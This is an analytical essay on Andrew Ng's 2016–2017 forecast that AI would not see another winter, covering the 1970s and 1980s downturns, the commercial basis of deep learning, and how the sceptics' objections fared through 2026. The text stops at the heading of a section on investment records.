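# Andrew Ng's 2016–2017 claim that no new AI winter is coming

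## What an AI winter is, and what caused the earlier ones

In late 2016 and 2017, Andrew Ng argued that there would not be another "AI winter". Ng was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and later headed the education company deeplearning.ai. His main reason was that one technique, deep learning, was already making money for companies.

An AI winter is a lasting, field-wide drop in AI funding and interest after a period of high expectations. In a 2018 essay for Technology's Stories, Colin Garvey similarly called it "a period of decline, pessimism, and low funding".

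Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable weights, and training strengthens some weights and weakens others until the outputs fit the examples. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that "deep" refers to the many layers between input and output. Such networks improve with more data and more computing power. A common way to train them is supervised learning, in which every example comes with its correct answer. For instance, an email is labeled "spam" or "not spam", and a picture of a handwritten digit is labeled with the digit it shows.

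### The 1984 panel

Researchers were already using the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the field's prospects at its annual meeting. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years ahead, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not work, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project makes no progress. In this scenario, every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott added that some people called this the "AI Winter".

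On this panel, Roger Schank of Yale feared the effect of big business on AI. Companies such as Xerox, Hewlett-Packard and Exxon were all setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers to staff them, so many of the recruits had done little more than read an AI book. Schank predicted that the groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions and got nothing. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon added that once big business was angry, the money for science would go too. Popular histories credit the panel with a different chain reaction, in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. The transcript contains no such sequence, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly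 irrelevant". The histories also sometimes name Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as one of the people who predicted this chain reaction, but he was not a panellist.

In the popular account, an AI winter starts when the mood changes, whereas in Schank's it starts when customers don't get their money's worth. Schank's account bears more directly on Ng's claim, because Ng thought deep learning had already proved worth the money.

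Most of the panelists were not very worried. Drew McDermott did not expect his worst case, or even a milder form of it. John McDermott listed false hopes that customers might have about what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed and how often a finished system would err. He argued that disappointment would leave people better informed rather than hostile. Ron Ohlander, who funded AI research at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, foresaw a shakeout among the new firms but thought government money would probably increase. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State suggested an "AI dusk". Someone in the audience asked which expert systems, apart from John McDermott's own, companies had used successfully in the previous five years. John McDermott named several, but he could not say how much anyone used them or what they saved, except at the one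 company he worked with.

### The 1970s: government patrons

The usual chronology has two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and one that began in 1987. In the first, the funding at stake came from governments. Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that DARPA, then called ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI during the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. AI had almost nothing to sell, which Haigh considers perhaps the chief reason the field depended so heavily on a few agencies. That dependence had already hurt machine translation, which lost its American funding after a government panel published a damning report on it in 1966.

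In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. His 1973 report supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. In standard accounts, the report wrecked British AI and led funders elsewhere to question the field more closely. According to Haigh, the council only wanted grounds to stop funding one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, though it was the most important in the country. He considers it unclear whether the report caused any wider collapse.

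In the United States, much of the cause lay outside AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research, and they barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while other accounts point to a 1969 amendment. Disappointment also played some part. In the early 1970s, DARPA had paid several centres to build systems that could understand continuous speech. The programme got a reputation for failure, and funding for speech research fell sharply. But Ohlander said at the 1984 panel that the agency had sacrificed the programme to newer interests and that most of its AI work had stayed intact. He was relying on what colleagues had told him, since he had not been there.

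Haigh concludes that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of American computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was gaining ground on the rest of computing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books over the same decade.

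These figures are hard to dispute as a measure of interest, but they don't measure funding. Haigh gives no series for total AI funding, and he allows that the few famous laboratories may well have suffered. Members of those laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain the decade's bad reputation. If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall across the whole field, the 1970s look like a period of tighter funding for elite laboratories in two countries rather than an AI winter.

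### The late 1980s: companies and the Pentagon

Nobody seriously disputes that the second AI winter happened. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024), Haigh calls it "the real AI winter" and says it lasted two decades.

The boom before it was based on expert systems, programs that reasoned from if–then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist to correct the rules that caused mistakes. The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules and turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a list of parts that would work together.

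How much XCON saved is uncertain. The figure in popular accounts is $40 million over six years, or a little under $7 million a year. Haigh reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year for XCON and one related system together. A third estimate, for XCON alone, is $25 million a year. DEC had reason to promote its success, so its figure deserves some suspicion, but the popular one may well be several times too low.

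The costs are easier to estimate. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which is nearly all of the savings by the lowest estimate but a small fraction of them by DEC's. DEC was large enough to afford that, but most companies were not. Firms that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

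According to popular histories, companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI by 1985, mostly in their own AI departments. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a similar figure of roughly $1 billion in commercial investment for 1985 and lists the problems customers found. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge. They could not learn, so people had to update them by hand whenever the world changed. Several of the new firms sold empty "shells", reasoning software without any rules, when collecting the rules was the expensive part. A system could also do its job well and still save little, because diagnosis, for example, takes up only a small part of a doctor's day.

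The Lisp machine business failed for a different reason. Lisp machines were expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. According to Senator, their makers could not keep up with general-purpose Unix workstations from Sun and Apollo, which had a far larger customer base. The usual account is that a half-billion-dollar industry vanished during 1987, but Senator does not give that figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. Buyers had found cheaper computers that ran the same programs, so their switch did not necessarily mean they had lost faith in AI. Still, the loss of customers ruined the manufacturers, just as expert systems were disappointing their owners.

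Public money had also fed the boom. After Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, American researchers, especially Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, campaigned for a national response. DARPA launched Strategic Computing in 1983 and promoted it to Congress by promising military applications. It assumed that existing AI methods would scale up once the hardware improved. Speech recognition went well, but little else did. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous land vehicle, much as Drew McDermott had imagined, and the agency's leaders turned towards high-performance computing. Haigh notes that Reagan-era budget cuts contributed.

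Both groups of funders therefore withdrew within a few years of each other. Haigh describes the effects. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. Groups inside companies could no longer win resources by calling their work AI. Some continued under other names, and rule-based automation returned in the 1990s as "business logic". Grants became scarcer, which hurt graduate students and postdocs most, though universities kept teaching AI. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. The slump was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

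XCON's success did not prevent any of this. One famous, profitable application did not show that other companies could get the same result at an affordable cost, which is why sceptics later cited the 1980s against Ng.

### Telling a winter from other downturns

AI research kept advancing during the second winter, so the winter was not a research plateau. In 1988, when funding was already disappearing, Judea Pearl published the book that gave AI a foundation in probability. IBM's statistical methods transformed speech recognition and machine translation, and by the end of the 1990s a home computer could take dictation. In 1996 the computer maker NCR built a neural network from Bell Labs into its cheque-reading machines. Much of this work was not called AI, which is partly why it did so little for AI's reputation.

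Publicity can also fall while funding continues. Self-driving cars disappointed the public for years, yet investors put more than $12 billion into companies developing them in 2021, above the average for the preceding decade.

A stock market crash is harder to distinguish from a winter, because it usually reduces investment to some extent. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, share prices collapsed and start-ups struggled to raise money, which met the funding half of the definition for a while. But interest in the internet didn't collapse. People used it more every year, and Senator classes it among the booms that events justified, despite its growing pains. Britain similarly kept its railways after railway shares lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850.

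In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), a post on an effective altruism forum, Erich Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment, and gave a 5% chance of one by 2030. Several readers objected that this was far too low for such a loose definition. One thought the dot-com crash would probably have met it, though nobody speaks of an "internet winter", and put the chance of a comparable fall in AI investment above 30%. Another gave an even higher figure, arguing that investment booms and busts along with the economy. Grunewald agreed that the definition was loose. He had chosen it to show that a winter looked unlikely even by a loose definition, and he accepted that investment could halve without "a real winter worthy of the name".

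According to his footnotes, corporate investment in AI apparently fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015, one percentage point short of the threshold. This happened in the middle of the deep learning revival, shortly before Ng made his claim, and histories of the field do not record a winter in 2015. A halving in a single year is therefore weak evidence of a winter by itself. It becomes strong evidence only if investment stays down for several years and people also lose interest in using the technology.

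## What Ng said, and the argument behind it

In December 2016, MIT Technology Review published an article on Ng's view under the headline "AI Winter Isn't Coming". Ng explained the view most fully in early 2017, in a talk at Stanford's business school titled *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*. He said that AI had been through perhaps two winters, that many disciplines have a few winters and then an "eternal spring", and that AI had now reached that spring.

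Someone had asked when AI would stop being the top technology, and Ng answered by comparing it to silicon. He said another material might replace silicon one day, but transistors and computing circuits would be around for a long time. He thought neural networks had reached the same point, because they were "creating so much value already" and because there was a clear roadmap for transforming several industries with existing ideas.

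He repeated the phrase at a Wall Street Journal dinner that February. According to *WSJ CIO Dinner on AI* (2017), notes posted online, he said of AI's earlier false hopes, "A lot of industries go through winter, winter, winter, and then an eternal spring."

In November 2017 Ng, by then head of deeplearning.ai, also spoke at EmTech MIT, MIT Technology Review's conference. His company's short summary of the talk, *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, lists why deep learning was taking off, what AI could not do, how to acquire data strategically, and what defines an internet company, but does not mention a new AI winter. He made the "eternal spring" remarks at the Stanford talk and the dinner.

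### The four premises

Ng never set out his case formally. Put together from his talks and interviews, it has four premises:

1. Deep learning already creates large commercial value, almost all of it through supervised learning.
2. Existing methods can transform many more industries without new breakthroughs.
3. The computing power available for neural networks will keep growing for several years.
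4. Funding that rests on earnings does not vanish when hype fades.

Ng stated the first three. The fourth is implicit, but the argument depends on it because the other three concern the technology and its uses, not its funding.

### The money deep learning already made

At Stanford, Ng estimated that AI accounted for at least "tens of billions, maybe hundreds of billions" of dollars of companies' market value. Almost all of this came from supervised learning. In online advertising, for example, the input is information about an ad and a user, and the output is whether the user will click. The big internet companies had vast records of ads and clicks to learn from, so they could predict clicks very well and show each user the most promising ads. Ng called this certainly one of the most lucrative uses of AI, and possibly the most lucrative.

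His other examples came mostly from Baidu, which used AI to power its web search, decide whether to approve consumer loans, route food-delivery drivers and estimate their arrival times. In an interview with the technology site Gigaom (2017), he said that AI had already transformed all of Baidu's major lines of business, including machine translation and restaurant recommendations. Use of speech recognition across Baidu's products had doubled in a year. Ng thought the technology had just become accurate enough to be convenient. A study by Stanford, Baidu and the University of Washington had found that speaking to a phone was three times as fast as typing on it, in both English and Chinese. He also said his AI team had about 1,300 scientists, engineers and other staff.

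Not all of this is evidence of earnings. The growth in speech use shows that people liked the feature, but Ng said in the same talk that Baidu often launched products to collect data rather than revenue, and made money from the data through a different product. A staff of 1,300 is an expense, and Xerox and Hewlett-Packard also had AI groups shortly before the winter of the late 1980s. Market value depends on what investors expect a company to earn in future, so it can fall as soon as hype fades. Advertising is his best example, because it was bringing in cash at the time and a company can count the extra clicks, but Ng gave no figure for how much of Baidu's advertising revenue came from deep learning.

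Lynch (2017), Stanford's report of the talk, includes an independent estimate from the research firm IDC. IDC put worldwide revenues from AI at $8 billion in 2016 and predicted more than $47 billion by 2020, or growth of about 56% a year. The 2016 figure is over three times what companies were spending on AI in 1985, after adjusting for inflation. It is hard to compare with Ng's estimate, which is of market value rather than a year's revenue. IDC was also probably counting sales of AI products and services, in which case it missed most of what Google or Baidu earned from better ad targeting. Still, the figure supports the modest version of Ng's first premise, that AI was already a real business in 2016.

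### Why known methods would go further

Ng had a standard graph to explain why AI had taken off when many of its ideas were decades old. It plotted a system's performance against the amount of data. Older machine learning algorithms improved with more data at first, then levelled off. A small neural network did somewhat better, and a larger one better again. Only a very large network kept improving as the data grew. The best results therefore required both a great deal of data and enough computing power to train a very large network. Engineers had only recently gained that much power, thanks largely to graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once.

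Baidu was working at the high-data end of this curve. It had trained its speech recognition on 50,000 hours of audio and expected to use about 100,000 hours, more than ten years of audio, in 2017. It had trained its face recognition on 200 million images, whereas the largest academic studies used perhaps 15 million.

If the curve is right, a company can improve its products by gathering data and buying computers, without waiting for a scientific discovery. Ng also described a "virtuous circle" in which a good product attracts users, who generate data that make the product better. Expert systems had no such advantage because people had to update their rules by hand. Ng did not make this comparison, but it is a good reason to think deep learning might not decline as they did.

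The curve, however, was a sketch with no units on either axis. Ng presented it as a summary of what he had seen in practice. It doesn't show how much more data or computing each improvement would require, which matters because a system can keep improving and still stop being worth the expense.

To help Baidu's product managers find uses for AI, Ng gave them the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a task with at most one second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Someone had previously told them to assume that AI could do anything, which Ng admitted had also led to some progress. Recognising the object in a photograph fits Ng's rule. So does much of a security guard's job, since watching a bank of screens breaks down into one-second judgments.

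The wording of Ng's rule varied. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the rule, quotes a 2016 version that covers only mental tasks and includes the word "probably" (Marcus, in *Deep Learning*). According to notes from the Wall Street Journal dinner, Ng said deep learning could already do anything a human can do in one second, though the note-taker may have shortened his words. At Stanford he said the rule was imperfect, with errors in both directions.

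Ng gave three reasons why AI advanced fastest on tasks that people could do. Human performance proves that the task is possible. People can supply the correct answers for training, as when radiologists label scans. And when the system gets something wrong, a person can often explain how to get it right. Progress tended to slow once a system passed human level, because these advantages ran out. Predicting the stock market was much harder for AI because few people, if any, can do it. Some tasks were exceptions because a machine could learn from far more data than any person could take in. One was predicting clicks on ads, which was Ng's most lucrative example even though it did not fit the one-second rule.

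Engineers can build nontrivial products within the rule by combining many small predictions. In a self-driving car, for example, supervised learning estimates the positions of other cars and pedestrians, and a separate component predicts where they will go next.

Ng expected these methods to reach almost every industry. He thought the transformation was well under way in financial technology, about halfway along in logistics and just beginning in healthcare. He and his friends challenged one another to name an industry that AI would not transform, and his best answer was hairdressing. Researchers were working on methods that might need less labelled data, such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. Ng hoped for breakthroughs there, but his forecast did not depend on them. In another interview, *An Advocate of Deep Learning* in strategy+business,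 he said supervised learning alone was on "a clear path" to creating much more value over the next several years.

Ng named two obstacles, shortages of data and talent, and thought talent was scarcer. A company that downloaded open-source software still needed somebody to work out what the input and the response should be, find the data and tune the algorithm to the business. Ng's teams regularly wrote full business plans for new products and then dropped them because they did not have enough people to pursue every good idea.

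Ng took the shortage of specialists as a sign of how many opportunities there were, but a similar shortage had also held back expert systems. Baidu had more than 600 million monthly mobile users, according to the San Jose Mercury News' *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016), and few companies had nearly as much data. Baidu's success is good evidence about large internet companies but weaker evidence about a hospital or a factory.

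### More computing power

A member of the Stanford audience asked what would happen to AI if Moore's law was ending. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ng agreed that single processors were no longer improving as they used to, but said this mattered less for neural networks. Training one involves performing the same operation on many numbers, so engineers can divide the work among many processors running side by side, which is hard to do for a program like a word processor. Ng had seen several chip makers' plans for such hardware and found them specific and credible. He was confident that computing power for neural networks would keep growing "for the next several years".

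He did not describe the plans in detail, so his listeners had to take this on trust. He also acknowledged that many AI problems lacked data rather than computing power, and faster chips would help less with those.

DARPA had made a similar bet on better hardware with Strategic Computing, and that bet mostly failed. Ng expected a different result because of his performance curve. Without the curve, the chip makers' plans would be evidence only that computers would get faster.

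### From earnings to funding

Ng came closest to stating the fourth premise when he said that neural networks would last because they were already creating so much value. But that remark, like his comparison with silicon, is about whether people will keep using a technology, and they can do that through a winter. Companies kept using rule-based software through the winter of the 1990s, which XCON's savings had not prevented. Earnings can prevent a winter only if they are spread across many companies and are large compared with what those companies and their investors spend.

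In 2017 there was some reason to think they were. Companies like Baidu and Google could pay for AI research out of their advertising income, so they did not depend on a government agency, as the laboratories of the 1960s had. But Baidu also funded some work because of earnings it only expected, and a company can revise its expectations. Ng told Gigaom, for example, that Baidu's self-driving team had grown within a year from 22 people to perhaps hundreds, after showing early promise and writing a convincing business plan.

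AI start-ups were more exposed because most of them depended on investors' money. In *The Future of AI*, Sinovation Ventures' transcript of a 2017 panel with Ng, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the investment firm, says that some start-up valuations were too high. He predicts that the bubble in China will burst within about 6 to 12 months, after which everything will return to normal. This fits the fourth premise, that useful work continues to attract money even when prices fall. Ng later worried, in *Understanding the AI Bubble*, that a collapse in one part of AI could scare investors away from the rest, though he did not expect it to happen.

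### What he conceded and what he left open

Ng acknowledged that there was hype. A talk by Ng (2016) was intended to "help separate hype from reality", according to its abstract. At Stanford he called deep learning "a bit overhyped" and AI "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence. He told Gigaom that human-level AI would need several breakthroughs, which might take ten years or a thousand. On the panel with Lee, he dismissed talk of exponential progress as an easy sound bite.

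These concessions make his forecast easier to defend, because it doesn't require AI to match human intelligence. But investors and customers may still have been expecting more than supervised learning could deliver, which is how Schank had thought a winter would start. The Gigaom interviewer came close to asking about this, suggesting that Ng was cautious because he remembered how excessive expectations had damaged AI's funding. Without discussing funding, Ng replied that aiming too high has its own drawback, since a team that sets out to cure malaria may do more good than one that sets out to cure every disease.

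He also left the forecast vague. He gave no end date or probability, and he didn't say how far funding would have to fall, or for how long, before he would call it a winter. Taken literally, "eternal spring" means there will never be another winter, but his reasons cover a much shorter period. He expected both the spread of supervised learning and the growth in computing power to continue for "several years", which supports a forecast of no winter in the few years after 2017 much better than one for the rest of the century.

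### His interest in the forecast

Ng stood to gain if people believed him. Baidu had made what he called massive investments in AI and was competing for scarce researchers. He was also co-chairman of Coursera, an online education company that grew out of courses like his on machine learning. After leaving Baidu he became founder and chief executive of deeplearning.ai, according to a short biography in MIT CSAIL's *AI is the New Electricity*. The company's business was teaching deep learning. At the Wall Street Journal dinner he advised large companies to hire a chief AI officer.

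At Stanford, Ng himself complained about this kind of conflict in other people. He said a small group warning about dangerous AI had "a clear financial incentive to drive the hype", because the hype brought them funding. The same suspicion applies to him, which is a reason to look for independent figures wherever he relied on his own. But his job let him see chip makers' plans and the results of dozens of AI projects, which most sceptics could not. He also repeated his claim about a clear roadmap on the panel with Lee, after leaving Baidu and before announcing what he would do next, so he was not merely promoting his employer.

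## How sceptics answered, and how their objections fared

Between 2017 and 2022, many people warned of a new AI winter, but most were discussing the field in general and few were answering Ng. Two critics, Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski, did name him, but both attacked his claims about the technology more than his forecast about funding.

### Inflated promises

In January 2018 Marcus called another winter one of the biggest risks of the hype around AI, and he used Ng's article in the Harvard Business Review as an example. Executives read the magazine, and Marcus thought the article promised them automation that was not close to ready. Machines could not reliably understand a sentence, contrary to Ng's one-second rule, and neural networks had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle and a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator. Marcus thought that if executives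 who had invested heavily were disappointed, and driverless cars disappointed people as well, the whole field could see a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. Schank had described much the same danger in 1984.

The turtle is weak evidence, because researchers had made it to fool a network. Marcus's evidence about language was better. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen models that answered questions by picking out words from a passage. When they added misleading sentences to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

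Ng had already hedged his rule and called deep learning overhyped. In October 2019, his newsletter discussed fears of a winter in a Halloween item, *AI Winter Sets In*. The item acknowledged a great deal of hype and urged people in the field to present their work honestly, but it found little sign of a winter. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before. This showed that investors had not yet lost patience, though investment would also be expected to grow rapidly just before a bust.

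Several of the promises did fail. Facebook launched M as a general-purpose personal assistant in 2015, then cut it back to a few tasks such as calendar entries. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, writes that OpenAI told recruits in 2016 that it would build human-level general intelligence by 2020. In the same account, *What is deep learning* (2025), the opening chapter of the latest edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that belief in imminent general intelligence led to OpenAI's founding and so helped bring about generative AI. If he is right, an inflated promise can attract funding for work that later makes money, which is the opposite of what Marcus feared. Marcus was right that expectations were running ahead of the technology. But he had warned only that a downturn was possible, and investors did not abandon the field when those promises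 failed.

### A technique near its limits

Other critics thought deep learning would soon stop improving. One was Michael Jordan, a machine learning expert at Berkeley, who was criticising chatbots rather than Ng. Vanian (2017), in *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a panel at which Jordan said human language was too complex for chatbots to master with techniques like deep learning. He said the chatbots of the day performed parlour tricks, giving replies loosely related to the conversation, and could not "say anything true about the real world". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, disagreed about the prospects and told the same panel that deep learning would keep advancing as computing hardware improved, much as Ng had argued.

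Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, disputed Ng's claim directly. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, had about 60 million adjustable weights. Piekniewski guessed that the largest models in 2018 had at least a thousand times as many, and asked whether they were even a hundred times as capable. Using an OpenAI chart of the computing power behind well-known systems, he argued that image recognition had stopped improving much by the time networks used 100 times AlexNet's computing power. The systems that used the most computing power were game players, which could generate their own practice data by simulation. He thought extra computing power would achieve little in other areas without at least ten times as much data.

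If so, Ng's performance curve levelled off after all. But ImageNet was a poor test of this. Piekniewski himself said that AlexNet and its successors had essentially solved it, and once a network gets nearly every image right, a bigger one has little room to improve. His other evidence was weaker. He counted Ng's tweets, which fell from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in early 2018, and took this as a sign of fading enthusiasm, but Ng was busy starting companies at the time. Piekniewski gave no date for the winter, which he compared to a stock market crash that is certain to come but impossible to time.

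MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion from a count of research papers. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large open archive, from 1993 to November 2018. Words connected with rules and logic had become rarer since 2000. Neural networks had overtaken rival methods in the 2010s, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward and punishment, was rising fast. None of these trends showed deep learning in decline, but Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington suggested that its era might soon end. He observed that a different technique had dominated each decade since the 1950s and said the 2020s should be no different. Even if he had been right, a change of technique would not have amounted to an AI winter, since neural networks had themselves displaced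 an older method around 2012 while interest in AI was growing.

By January 2020 a milder view had become common. The BBC's *Researchers* (2020) asked people in the field whether a winter was near. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn", and several others agreed. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau". Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said that adding data and computing power had brought impressive advances but would not suit every problem. But Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thought the field was only scratching the surface, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said it was still in its "wonder years". These were interviews, not a poll, so they cannot show how many researchers held each view. In October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) was still asking whether nearly ten years of hype were about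 to end in a winter.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Chatbots like it use very large networks trained to predict the next word of a text. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on enormous amounts of ordinary writing. By 2025, Chollet writes, some of these networks had hundreds of billions of weights, thousands of times as many as AlexNet. In 2018, Marcus had discussed a similar method, training a network to predict the next frame of a video. He thought it was useful but did not expect it to fix deep learning's basic weaknesses.

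Chollet had also been too cautious. In *What is deep learning?*, the 2017 Manning version of his chapter, he expected believable dialogue systems to "remain elusive for a long time". His 2025 version puts fluent chatbots first in its list of achievements. In October 2026 Google's chief executive announced that its Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Jordan was therefore right about the chatbots of 2017 but wrong about what deep learning could do with language. Ng had not foreseen this route either, since he expected most of the value to come from supervised learning.

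Marcus argued more broadly that deep learning alone would not produce general intelligence. Chollet still believes that today's systems automate skills but lack the ability to adapt, which is what he calls intelligence. Both could be right without an AI winter following, because customers pay for systems that do a useful job. Ng had never claimed that general intelligence was near.

### Late products

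Driverless cars were the sceptics' favourite example. Two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Piekniewski called them by far the biggest blow to deep learning's reputation. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, a general warning from 2018, lists some of the dates companies had committed themselves to: Elon Musk of Tesla had said a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, General Motors was aiming for 2019, and Ford was aiming for 2021.

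Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that self-driving cars would be ready even by the early 2020s. Test cars carried safety drivers who took over when the software had problems. To be safe enough in time, he said, the cars would need to reduce these interventions by more than 60% every year. The actual reduction was about 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. A yearly cut of 60% leaves about 1% of the original interventions after five years. A yearly cut of 20% leaves a third after five years and takes about twenty years to reach 1%.

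Ng's newsletter conceded that self-driving cars had trouble classifying images and making decisions, and that critics might hold such failures against the whole field. It answered that researchers knew about the shortcomings and were working on them.

Tesla, General Motors and Ford all missed their dates. But the technology arrived much sooner than Moore's slower rate implied. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned mainly by Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

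Waymo's remote staff still assisted its cars about four times per 100 rides in California that quarter. The company had also stopped using freeways for more than two months before resuming at the end of July. In a follow-up post, *AI winter* (October 2018), Piekniewski had written that Waymo was nowhere near serious deployment and even further from making it economical. His first point is now out of date, but his second still holds. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger aboard. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same three months, though it includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is uncertain.

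The critics were therefore right about the carmakers' dates, and perhaps about the cost, but wrong if they thought deep learning could not be part of a working driverless car. The delays did not drive investors away for good either. Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion.

Medical diagnosis is harder to judge. Popular Science had included "robotic radiologists" among AI's promises, but *Ten Years after ImageNet* still found in 2022 that AI had not had the expected impact on healthcare, despite plenty of data. Marcus had suggested one reason, that doctors might want to know how a system had reached its decision and a neural network could not easily show them. Chollet wrote in 2017 that "your doctor doesn't yet use AI". In his 2025 edition, he lists among deep learning's successes that it now helps radiologists and oncologists interpret scans,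 a more modest role than a robotic radiologist would have. He gives no figures for how many hospitals use such systems or what they save, so his remark supports only the claim that the technology works as an assistant. The sceptics were right that medicine would be slow to change, which fits Ng's view in 2017 that its transformation was just beginning.

### Expert systems had made money too

The most serious objection to Ng's argument concerns the 1980s. Chollet came close to making it in a 2017 chapter that doesn't mention Ng. He wrote that a few early successes with expert systems had set off a wave of corporate spending, which faded because the systems were "expensive to maintain, difficult to scale, and limited in scope". He thought deep learning might be in the optimistic phase of the same cycle. Piekniewski also compared the two periods. Tesla's AI director, Andrej Karpathy, expected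 engineers to train software instead of writing it, which reminded Piekniewski of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

Neither of them drew the conclusion most damaging to Ng's claim, that commercial value alone cannot prevent a winter. That conclusion follows from the history, since XCON was saving its owner millions of dollars a year when the last winter began.

How much this matters depends on how good a business expert systems were. A writer who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the business never grew very large and that the companies selling the technology did not prosper much. If that experience was typical, the 1980s boom produced less revenue than the spending figures suggest and is a weaker precedent for the collapse of a profitable industry.

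A defender of Ng could also say that the uses of AI in 2016 were cheaper to maintain and broader, though the claim about breadth is doubtful. *A brief history of AI* (2021) states that most American corporations benefited from expert systems by 1988, although it counts companies that were only doing research on them. In 2016 the clearest earnings came from a few internet companies. These companies differed from others in making so many predictions for so many users that they could earn a lot from a small improvement in advertising or search.

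Outside the internet, deep learning often had to compete with good existing software. Piekniewski, who had worked for a company that inspected electronics, made this point about Ng's venture into industrial inspection. Ng had shown a video of a deep learning system recognising a faulty solder pad. Piekniewski said existing machines could already scan a large circuit board, build a 3D model and check every joint within fractions of a second. He accepted that deep learning might improve on these machines, but a system that merely worked would not be enough to compete with them.

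The claim about maintenance is stronger, but only partly holds. Hao notes that machine learning extracts its rules from data, so people need not write them by hand. But the systems still need maintenance. Marcus cites a 2014 paper by Google engineers that called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt". A team can quickly build a system that works in familiar conditions, then spend years dealing with its failures when the data change. Google Flu Trends, for instance, predicted flu well from people's searches at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Large language models later strengthened the case for lower maintenance costs, because one model can do many jobs with little or no retraining, but Ng's defenders could not have cited them in 2016.

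Ng's newsletter gave a more direct economic answer, saying that AI was earning significant revenue, which could sustain investment, and that research depended less than ever on governments and institutions. The second point is a real difference from the 1980s, when there was "a flood of public money", according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*. But companies also pulled out in the late 1980s, so replacing governments with companies helps only if the companies can afford to wait. Some, such as Alphabet, clearly can. It kept funding DeepMind, which the newsletter noted had cost it $570 million as of 2018. In the quarter when Waymo's division lost $2.05 billion, Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion. Continued funding therefore depends on the owner's other profits as well as on AI's own earnings, and the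 newsletter gave no figure for the revenue it called significant.

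## What the investment record from 2017 to 2026 shows

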